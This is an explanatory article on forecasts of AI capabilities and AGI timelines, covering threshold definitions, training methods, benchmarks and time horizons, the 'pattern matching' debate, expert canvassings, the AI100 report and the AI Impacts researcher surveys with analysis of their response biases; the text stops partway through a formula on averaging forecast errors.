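# Forecasting AI capabilities over the next two decades: what experts predict, whether pattern-matching systems can become general intelligence, and how past predictions fared

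## What is being forecast, and what "pattern matching" means

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities are estimates of when machines will be able to do work that now takes a person. Some concern a single task, such as folding laundry or proving a publishable theorem. The ones that attract the most attention concern human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which machines match or exceed people across most mental work. There is no established way to make such estimates well, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so researchers combine several noisy methods: extrapolating trends, building economic models and asking experts.

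Groups that gave forecasts in 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose text was largely drafted by language models, counts the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. In February 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The median expert on a panel surveyed in April and May named 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers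 by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

Part of this spread depends on who answers. Company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else and have money to raise, as 80,000 Hours notes, while academic authors know the technology but have no particular skill in forecasting. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical than the company staff about scenarios of explosive growth. Differing definitions explain another part of the spread, but not all of the rest. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

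### The thresholds, and one job measured against them

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the main term in a series of surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. It is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that needs a person's help doesn't count. Respondents disregard tasks for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They judge whether such machines could exist, regardless of how employers would use them.

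Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations. It arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. The two thresholds look almost identical, since an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. Yet in the fourth survey, from December 2024, the dates for a 50% chance were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Sarma and colleagues misread FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to disregard adoption. Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have made the same mistake.

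AGI has no agreed definition, so each forecast needs its own. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same publication instead defines it as top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and leaves out cost. The Metaculus question has four conditions, one of which involves general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours considers the question too strict because of the robotics condition, and too lax because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to carry through a long project or produce a new scientific insight.

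A hospital pharmacist's job shows how these definitions can give different results. The pharmacist checks prescriptions against a patient's other drugs and kidney function, works out doses, advises doctors, and prepares sterile infusions by hand. Suppose a software system does all the desk work better than nine in ten pharmacists, but costs three times as much as employing one. For this occupation, the system meets the panel's AGI definition, provided that pharmacy counts as primarily non-physical. It does not meet the definition of HLMI, because it costs more than a pharmacist and cannot prepare infusions. For the same reasons, pharmacy is not yet fully automatable.

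If the cost fell to a tenth of a pharmacist's and a robot could prepare infusions more reliably than people do, pharmacy would be fully automatable, even if the law still required a human signature and no hospital had bought the robot. FAOL would still require surgery, electrical work and every other occupation to be automatable too. The case is less clear if a machine exists for each of the pharmacist's listed tasks but none can detect that an odd infusion order and a worried call from the ward concern the same mistake. Whether that counts as HLMI without FAOL depends on whether detecting the connection is itself a task. Respondents have to decide this themselves because the surveys don't specify it.

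Different groups also use the label HLMI for different targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, uses it for machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The pharmacist's infusions could fall into the remaining tenth, and the definition doesn't consider cost. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI", but defines it as being better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work. It would therefore be a mistake, or at least premature, to attribute the difference between that 2030 and the AI Impacts survey's 2042 to optimism.

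Forecasts can also cause confusion because they refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and work, and when it measurably affects the economy. The gaps can be long. Productivity gains from electric power in American factories came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster, so this precedent may not apply to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

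### How developers make current systems

Nearly all the systems in these debates are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Most are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes how much weight to give every earlier token, combines their information using those weights, and repeats this through many layers. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

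In the first phase of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. These adjustments reduce the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A token that received a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one that received 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident errors raise the average sharply. The calculation measures only how well the network predicts the text and includes no term for truth or reasoning.

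Later training phases have other targets. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a problem many times. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking whether the answer is right or the code runs.

The third ingredient is computation at answer time. A transformer performs a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so a system that must answer at once has little room for intermediate results. If it first writes out its working, each step becomes input for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once users prompted models to work step by step, instead of rising gradually as the models grew. Current systems write out long workings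 without being told to, and developers can improve the answers by allowing more of this.

### Two yardsticks: benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare different systems or the same system over time. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult graduate-level science questions, and the leading models now score above experts with doctorates. Such a result is more informative about knowledge than about practical work, just as a pharmacist's licensing exam marks are only a limited guide to how they would handle a night shift on the ward. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that systems often reach the maximum achievable score on leading benchmarks within two years of release, and test questions end up in training data.

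The time horizon is an attempt at a scale without a fixed ceiling. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Success becomes rarer as the human time grows, and METR fits a curve to this decline. In simplified form the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

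where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls off. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 0.8, which works out at $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/b}$. With $b = 1$, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

Horizons at different success rates are therefore not comparable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. Its estimate for a preview of Anthropic's later Mythos model was shorter, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, but that was at an 80% success rate and was about double the previous best at that rate. A horizon measures how long a skilled person would need for a task, and the model may finish the same task in minutes.

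### Three claims inside one phrase

Sceptics of early dates often argue that systems made this way "only match patterns". This can be a claim about the training objective, the internal process, or failure on unfamiliar cases, and each claim needs different evidence.

"Pattern matching" can be a claim about the training objective, meaning that developers trained the system to reproduce regularities in data. This is true of the first phase of training, and a description of the training method is enough to show it. The claim fits reinforcement learning less well, because a correct answer can earn full reward even if it resembles nothing in the training text.

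In the claim about process, pattern matching means that the network produces an answer by drawing on regularities in its training data, rather than by applying a procedure that also works on unfamiliar cases. The third claim, about results, is that the system does badly on out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from its training examples.

The first claim entails neither of the others, as addition shows. Suppose developers train a network only to predict the digits after the equals sign in written sums. One way to predict well is to store the sums. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and a large network could store all their sums. But there are about eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. Another way is to add column by column and carry. The two methods can predict equally well on the training sums but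 differ on sums outside the training set, so the objective alone does not reveal which method the network has learned.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the objective still makes shallow solutions likely, because training reinforces any regularity that improves prediction, including accidental ones. Others argue that when the data are too varied to store, a general procedure is a more efficient way to predict them, so training should tend towards it. Both arguments are about what is likely, and each may hold for different tasks in the same network, so researchers have to test each case by experiment.

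How often a network fails may not show whether it matches patterns or follows a procedure. Stored regularities might cover pharmacy so densely that a network relying on them almost never meets a truly unfamiliar prescription, and so rarely fails. A network with a correct method of carrying might still drop a digit in a forty-digit sum, as people do. The boundary between pattern and procedure is also not sharp, since carrying is itself a regularity, one that covers every sum instead of a few. It is probably more useful to ask how wide a range of cases a network's regularities cover than whether it "really" reasons.

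The third claim matters most for forecasts because HLMI, FAOL and the usual definitions of AGI are based on performance. A pharmacist regularly meets a drug approved last month or a patient with a combination of illnesses that no textbook describes. If systems keep failing on such cases, they won't be able to do "every task", even if their benchmark scores keep rising. The definition in the Cybernews poll explicitly includes activities unlike those for which the system was first trained.

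Whether more of the same training will remove these failures is, for now, partly a matter of judgement. Researchers collect expert judgement in three ways. In a canvassing, they invite selected experts to answer mostly open-ended questions and do not claim the answers represent a wider population. In a survey, they ask fixed questions of a large, defined group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year, and combine the answers statistically. In a repeated panel, they question the same people at intervals to see who has changed their mind and by how much.

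## Canvassing experts with open questions

In 2004, Elon University in North Carolina and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, began canvassing experts about the future of digital life. Elon has continued the series alone since 2023, through its Imagining the Digital Future Center. The centre mostly asks how AI will affect people's lives, and seldom asks when machines will be able to do particular things. Contributors answer at whatever length they like.

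### From invitation to published report

For the latest round, the centre invited more than 4,000 people, including technologists, academics, policy analysts, independent researchers and professional commentators (Anderson and Rainie, 2026, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*). Between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, 386 people answered at least one question and 251 answered the open one.

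After some multiple-choice questions, participants were invited to write an essay. The invitation, reprinted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, opens with the premise that AI systems "are likely to begin to play a much more significant role" in decisions, work and daily life. Five questions follow, on how people might embrace or resist the change, which capacities they should cultivate, what would help them, what to do now, and which new vulnerabilities might arise. Contributors can address just one of these, so two essays in the same report may be about different things.

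The organisers then sort the essays into themes by grouping recurring arguments. In 2026 they used language models to help find the themes and arrange the report, but not to write it. Of 197 essayists who answered a question about their own use of language models, 74% said they had written without one, 19% said they had used one somewhat and 7% said that using one had made a significant difference.

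The centre publishes a summary with percentages and themes, and a 376-page full report that prints the experts' responses, so readers can check the themes against the essays. The summary rarely gives the number of experts who hold a view. It attributes views to "many", "some" or "a share of these experts", which shows that a worry exists but not how common it is.

### How the Delphi method differs

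In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, experts see each other's answers and can revise their own. A coordinator sends out a questionnaire, collects the replies anonymously, and sends back a summary. The summary usually gives the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, along with reasons from people whose answers were far from the rest. Everyone then answers again, and the process repeats for a few rounds or until the answers stop changing.

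Suppose five experts estimate that machines could do all of a hospital pharmacist's job by 2030, 2034, 2040, 2048 and 2080. The coordinator reports a median of 2040, with the middle half of estimates running from 2034 to 2048. The expert who said 2080 explains that preparing sterile infusions is much harder to automate than checking prescriptions. The expert who said 2030 realises that she had considered only the desk work. In the second round, she moves to 2038 and the expert who said 2080 moves to 2060. The median is still 2040, but the middle half now runs from 2038 to 2048.

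A canvassing would have published five essays, one of them with her oversight uncorrected. But Delphi participants may move towards the median simply because it is the median, in which case the narrower range is not evidence of accuracy. Canvassed experts write alone, so they avoid that pressure but never have to answer objections.

### The canvassings from 2018 to 2026

Pew and Elon published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* in December 2018. They had asked whether advancing AI would leave most people better off in 2030 than in 2018, or would reduce their autonomy so much that they would be no better off. Of 979 respondents, 63% expected most people to be better off and 37% did not. The written answers were more pessimistic than the percentages suggest. Even hopeful contributors worried about people losing control over their own lives, and others wrote about the abuse of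 data, lost jobs and autonomous weapons.

*As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes in Digital Life by 2035* (June 2023) asked contributors for the most beneficial and most harmful changes they expected. The organisers began collecting answers a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among 305 respondents, 42% were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited. Confidence may have fallen since the 2018 round, but the percentages can't establish this because the two rounds had different questions and participants.

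The February 2024 report, on AI's impact by 2040, added a public poll. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 328 experts took part in the autumn of 2023; 251 answered multiple-choice questions and 166 wrote answers. The open question was how life would have changed by 2040 and what people were most likely to gain and lose. The organisers found five themes in the replies: people will have to rethink what it means to be human; societies will have to rebuild or replace entrenched systems; AI could greatly weaken humanity; people, not the technology, are the real problem and the solution; and there will be important benefits.

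The polling company Ipsos asked 1,021 American adults many of the same multiple-choice questions. On most of the shared topics, the experts were more often pessimistic than the public. For example, 70% of the experts expected AI's effect on wealth inequality to be more negative than positive, compared with 37% of the public. The figures were 79% and 66% for privacy, and 67% and 51% for politics and elections. Employment was an exception, with 43% of the experts and 55% of the public pessimistic.

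*Being Human in 2035*, published in April 2025, covered changes in people's own capacities and behaviour. Most of the hundreds of experts who took part expected "deep and meaningful" change, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, and some expected it to be revolutionary. Many feared for people's sense of purpose and for how they think, feel and relate to one another. Some hoped for gains in curiosity, decision-making and creativity. In a separate national survey that July, Americans expected more harm than good for all twelve capacities it covered.

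By the 2026 round, the growing role of AI had become the starting point. Lee Rainie, the centre's director, told Elon News Network that people already knew of the concerns about AI, so he and his colleagues "began to ask about solutions". Anderson and Rainie report that 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and 13% thought this was 20 to 30 years away. A majority (56%) expected AI that advanced to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Asked how resilient people would be, 45% chose "a little" or "not at all".

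The contributors worried most about loss of agency, which had also been a leading concern in 2018. They described systems that make decisions about loans, jobs and medical care that the people affected cannot understand or contest. They also feared that synthetic content would destroy agreement about basic facts, that work would disappear along with the identity it gives people, and that users would trust AI systems too much because their answers are fluent and confident.

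### What contributors said about general intelligence

The autumn 2023 round included direct questions about AGI, which the Imagining the Digital Future Center described as the idea that computers could perform any intellectual task a human can, or even surpass human intelligence. Respondents split evenly on whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that someone had achieved AGI. Forty-eight percent thought it very or somewhat likely that AGI could pose an existential risk to humanity at some point, probably after 2040, while 47% thought this very or somewhat unlikely.

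The even split does not imply a median date of 2040, because "likely" may mean a 55% chance to one respondent and 95% to another. The question is also about when scientists agree that the capability exists, which could be years after it is achieved.

Few of the predictions the centre selected from the 2026 essays address whether language models can become generally intelligent. Ray Wang, a technology analyst, comes closest. He expects "physical AI", which combines data from cameras and other sensors, to go beyond the online data that language models use now. He thinks the systems are limited by the data they take in, and he expects developers to overcome this. John Smart, a futurist, predicts that AI systems will eventually claim to be conscious and that people will grant them rights. Roger Spitz, who runs a foresight institute in San Francisco, thinks the greater danger is "superstupidity",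 meaning people's reliance on systems they don't understand.

Anderson and Rainie also summarise a complaint that AI systems favour "predictive patterns over individual nuance". Sceptics make a similar charge about pattern matching, but the contributors' complaint concerns decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan. It could apply even to a system that passes every test of reasoning, if its owner uses it to sort applicants by their resemblance to earlier ones. The danger Spitz describes doesn't require AGI either. Much of what these experts foresee could therefore happen even if current approaches stop well short of human-level AI, so their essays are weak evidence about whether those approaches will reach it.

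### What the method finds, and what it can't settle

Open questions can turn up answers that the organisers had not thought to ask for. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *New Report* (2026), Rainie says that he and his colleagues had been wondering about individual resilience, but that the experts insisted on starting with institutions. A checklist of personal traits would have missed this. The experts' focus was perhaps less surprising than he suggests, since the essay question mentioned "societies" and "systems resilience", but most contributors went further than the wording required.

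The essays also give reasons, which are useful to forecasters even when the conclusions are not. Daniel Rasmus, an analyst, argues that systems of AI agents will fail socially before they fail technically, through conflicting objectives, uncoordinated decisions and gaps in accountability. If he is right, agents could be able to do a job long before they are deployed to do it. A question only about when agents will be able to do the job would not capture that argument.

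The percentages are much less useful. The organisers themselves call the exercise a "non-scientific canvassing" with a non-random sample, and add that contributors speak for themselves and not for their employers. For a random sample of size $n$ in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives roughly 3 percentage points for the Ipsos poll, close to the 3.2 that the centre reports. The same formula would put 3.8 points around the 82% in the 2026 canvassing, but that number would be meaningless, because the respondents decided for themselves whether to take part. Fewer than one in ten did. Even if all 386 answered that question, about 317 people are known to expect the larger role within ten years. Depending on what everyone else thought, the share among 4,000 invited experts could be anything from 8% to 98%. The truth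 is surely nowhere near either end, but nothing in the canvassing itself narrows the range.

The choice of whom to invite may matter just as much. In autumn 2023, Elon's experts were gloomier than the public on most subjects. But in a Pew survey that Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The questions differed, which could explain part of the reversal. "Expert" can also refer to different kinds of people, and a group that includes policy analysts and professional commentators may well see AI differently from one made up of people who build it.

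A canvassing also doesn't show how much the wording affected the replies, because everyone receives the same question. Surveys that randomly assign different wordings can measure this.

Scoring the predictions later is even harder, because it requires an event that outsiders can observe, a deadline and preferably a probability. "A significantly larger role" has a deadline but no threshold, so almost any outcome could be read as fulfilling it. Nigel Cameron, another 2026 contributor, predicts that institutions will keep lowering the retirement age so that employment appears to stay high. This is easier to check than most of the predictions because retirement ages are on record, but the published extract gives neither a year nor a country. The centre's archive includes a December 2020 review of what experts had predicted for that year, but the results of such a review depend heavily on how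 generously the reviewer interprets loosely worded statements.

### A panel that agrees on one text

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, also has invited experts write in their own words, but they produce a single report together. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed the project after a 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future raised more questions than one study could settle, and Stanford took it on in 2014. According to AI100, a standing committee recruits a study panel every five years, made up of researchers who build AI systems or examine their social effects. Each panel answers the same questions as its predecessor.

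The third report appeared on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired a panel of 12 that included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. The panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power. It says that scaling is now running short of new high-quality data and that the computation for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

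In Constantin's headline, scaling is "running out of road", a stronger claim than the panel's own summary. According to the takeaways that Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the constraints are "shifting the frontier" towards reasoning and computation at answer time. This is a claim about where progress will come from, not a limit on what AI systems will be able to do. The last takeaway is that another five years at the current pace should surprise people as much as the previous five did.

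According to the same takeaway, few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. Smith lists mathematics and software development among the fields people had believed were beyond AI's reach. In a talk at Stanford on 18 November, Wooldridge revisited the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why AI insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026).

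This history should somewhat lower confidence in the new panel's view of scaling. Its members come from the same kinds of background as the earlier panel's, but they have watched five more years of scaling, and a shortage of data is a more specific reason for doubt than a general feeling that a method must soon stop working. An agreed text also hides how many of the 12 members hold a view and how firmly, which signed essays would reveal. None of the takeaways attaches a probability to a claim or gives a date for human-level AI. AI100 puts the same questions to each new panel, unlike a canvassing that changes its questions every year. If the five-year cycle holds, the 2031 panel can check whether data and computing costs held scaling back.

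## Surveys of thousands of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The groups were the participants in two conferences, the members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. About 170 people replied, and the median year for a 50% chance fell between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group.

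Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". The AI Impacts surveys set a much higher bar, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues attach the older definition to the newer results, which makes the later respondents look more cautious than they were. AI Impacts kept the basic design of asking a defined group for years and probabilities on stated milestones, but surveyed a far larger group.

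### How AI Impacts runs its survey

AI Impacts sends its surveys to researchers who published at leading venues in the previous year, so nobody has to judge who counts as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal, collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the emails bounced.

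The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people would not accept or refuse because of their opinions. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients could still find out more, because the invitation included the organisers' names and institutions and links to earlier rounds.

The organisers tested whether payment would increase replies by offering $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so the organisers offered everyone $50 to take the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

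The surveys assign questions to respondents at random. In 2023 each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of the 39 tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. The wording of some questions also varies at random. Half of the respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being reached, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. Because the two halves were chosen at random, a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

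Before the analysis, the organisers discard impossible answers, such as those that make a milestone less likely to have been reached by a later year than by an earlier one. In 2023 they removed roughly 8% of the answers about milestones, mostly for this reason or because they were incomplete. They kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

They also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, citations, the year each person began a doctorate, and whether the person worked in industry. This comparison shows which kinds of people the survey undercounts, but it can't reveal the opinions of those who never replied.

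### Four rounds

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the second round, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally reported a wait of 36.6 years.

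AI Impacts published the fourth round only in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations to authors from the same six venues, then removed 472 of the 2,052 replies (23%) because they came from people it had invited by mistake. Grace (2025), who has led all four rounds, replies to critics in *FAQ* and criticizes a larger study by O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys. Removing people invited by mistake is easier to defend than removing eligible ones, but a mailing list with that many errors was an imprecise way to reach the intended group.

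Between the first round and the fourth, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight years of that drop are the time that passed between the two rounds. The other 19 reflect a change in opinion or in who responded.

Nearly all of the shift came after 2022. The forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the second and third rounds, when ChatGPT was released, and another five years earlier by December 2024. Among respondents who answered in years, the mean excluding the most extreme answers moved by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

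The jump more likely reflects a real change of opinion than a change in who was surveyed. In the 2023 round, authors from the four added venues and authors from the two original conferences gave dates for HLMI that differed by about three months. Each round surveyed the previous year's authors rather than the same people, so the share of newcomers may have changed, but time in the field made no significant difference to the dates in 2023, at least among the 200 or so respondents in that comparison.

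The dates for a 10% chance moved less steadily, from 2025 in the first round to 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third. TIME (2024) reported the 2027 date as a 10% chance that machines could outperform people in "almost every task", although the question asked about every task.

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to predict that HLMI would arrive much sooner, but their opinions on what would follow it hardly changed. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median chance that machines would be "vastly better" than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI rose from 50% to 60%.

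### What researchers expected of particular tasks

For the task questions, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a suitable system in less than a year. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They gave three tasks at least an even chance by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, producing a new song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from one by Taylor Swift, and downloading an open-source language model and improving it with further training. They expected folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee to become feasible somewhat later.

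Respondents put research and mathematics much later. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Installing the electrical wiring in a new house and carrying out a machine-learning study good enough for a leading conference also came near the end of the list.

The survey asked about 32 of these tasks in both 2022 and 2023. Their predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Part of the difference is that a date eight years away has less room to move than one 38 years away. Even so, the expected wait for HLMI shrank by about a third, a larger proportion than for most of the tasks.

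Of the 18 tasks on the 2016 list, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds, even though HLMI had an earlier one. Both shifts can be reasonable, since the tasks still come well before HLMI. But they suggest that respondents did not work out a date for "every task" by thinking about the hardest individual tasks. The organisers also complicated the comparison by keeping every task from 2016 on the list, even if they thought machines could already do it. A respondent who treated such a task as unsolved had to give it a future date.

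When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, respondents most often named one close to their own work, in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). They may know the hidden difficulties of their own jobs better than those of other jobs, or they may think highly of their own work. However, among those who answered in years, the expected wait until machines could do an AI researcher's job fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023.

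### Who replied, and who never got an invitation

Critics have mostly attacked the survey's questions about human extinction, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The median respondent gave extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power a 5% chance in 2023, and 10% in December 2024. One objection is that people who worry about AI are more likely to take part. If so, the HLMI dates could also be too early, because people who think powerful AI is close have more reason to respond.

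Suppose half of the respondents expect HLMI before a certain year, and people with that view were $r$ times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share among all the invited researchers is then

$$\frac{1/r}{1/r + 1} = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

With $r = 1.5$, they make up 40% of the invited researchers rather than half, so the true median would be later than the survey's. Response rates differed by similar amounts between some groups in 2023. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate.

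Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more eager to reply, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, as the whole group, which is good evidence that people focused on AI safety did not produce that median. The evidence for the HLMI date is weaker, since it rests only on the small share of respondents (7.6%) who had thought a great deal about its timing.

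People may also decline to take part because they dislike the survey. In 2024 the organisers let those who declined explain why, but only 12 did. Two of them said they feared such research would have bad consequences, such as drawing attention away from present-day problems.

The available figures allow a rough correction for the lower response rate among people who took their first degree in Asia. They replied at 84% of the average rate and made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question in 2023 and whose region is known. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If they had replied at the average rate, they would have been about 46% of the sample, and the combined date would have been roughly 0.8 years earlier ($0.07 \times 11$).

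Reweighting can't correct for people who were never invited. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest round, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The comparison with non-respondents can't detect this, because it covers only people who had published there. In interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers were less sceptical than academics about explosive growth, so including more of them would probably have produced an earlier HLMI date. It is hard to guess how much earlier. Most of the characteristics the organisers checked in 2023 had no significant relation to the HLMI date, but "industry" in those data includes many firms that don't build the most capable models.

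The latest answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The respondents had not seen Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost a year after they answered. There is no evidence that the HLMI date kept moving at the pace of the previous interval, when it moved five years earlier in 14 months. That pace would have brought it to 2034 or 2035 by September 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using its own definition of AGI, still named 2050 that spring. The 2042 date is therefore best treated as what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

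### Skipped questions and the organisers' connections

Only 774 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave a usable answer on the full automation of labour, because the survey showed that question to only a random subset of them. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest response rate was 90%, for the question about when machines would be able to do the job of an AI researcher.

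Drop-outs could not have changed the 2023 results much either. Of every 100 people who began, 95 finished. Even if the other five would all have given later dates than anyone who stayed, the true median would be about the 50th-earliest of the 95 answers instead of the 48th. Grace applies a similar worst case to the extinction questions and finds that the median stays at 5%.

Her defence is weaker for the 2022 round, which only 73% of respondents finished. Suppose 100 people started, and the 27 who dropped out all expected HLMI earlier than the 73 who finished. The true median would then be about the 23rd-earliest of the 73 remaining answers, instead of the 37th. The 2022 date would be far too late, and the missing answers would explain much of the 13-year drop that followed. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, particularly as the 2016 round produced almost the same date, but the 2022 date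 is less certain than the later one.

The survey's organisers have also drawn suspicion. AI Impacts has ties to researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support such work, funded the survey. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. With each logo, 8% to 9% of recipients replied before any reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

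Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. These replies reasonably answer the charge of deliberate distortion, but the organisers' interests could still influence which questions they ask. This matters less for the HLMI dates, because that question has stayed almost the same since 2016 and a slant in it could not easily explain why the answers moved. The organisers have also published the questions and the anonymised data from 2023, so critics can run their own analysis.

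### Whether researchers can forecast at all

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that subject experts in other fields have often forecast badly. HLMI also includes tasks well outside the respondents' field, such as preparing a hospital's sterile infusions, about which a specialist in language models may know nothing.

The individual answers differ so much that most of them must be far from the truth. An average can still be accurate if the errors cancel out, but this works only to the extent that they are independent. Let each respondent's error have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and let any two respondents' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the error in the average of $n$ answers is then

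$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

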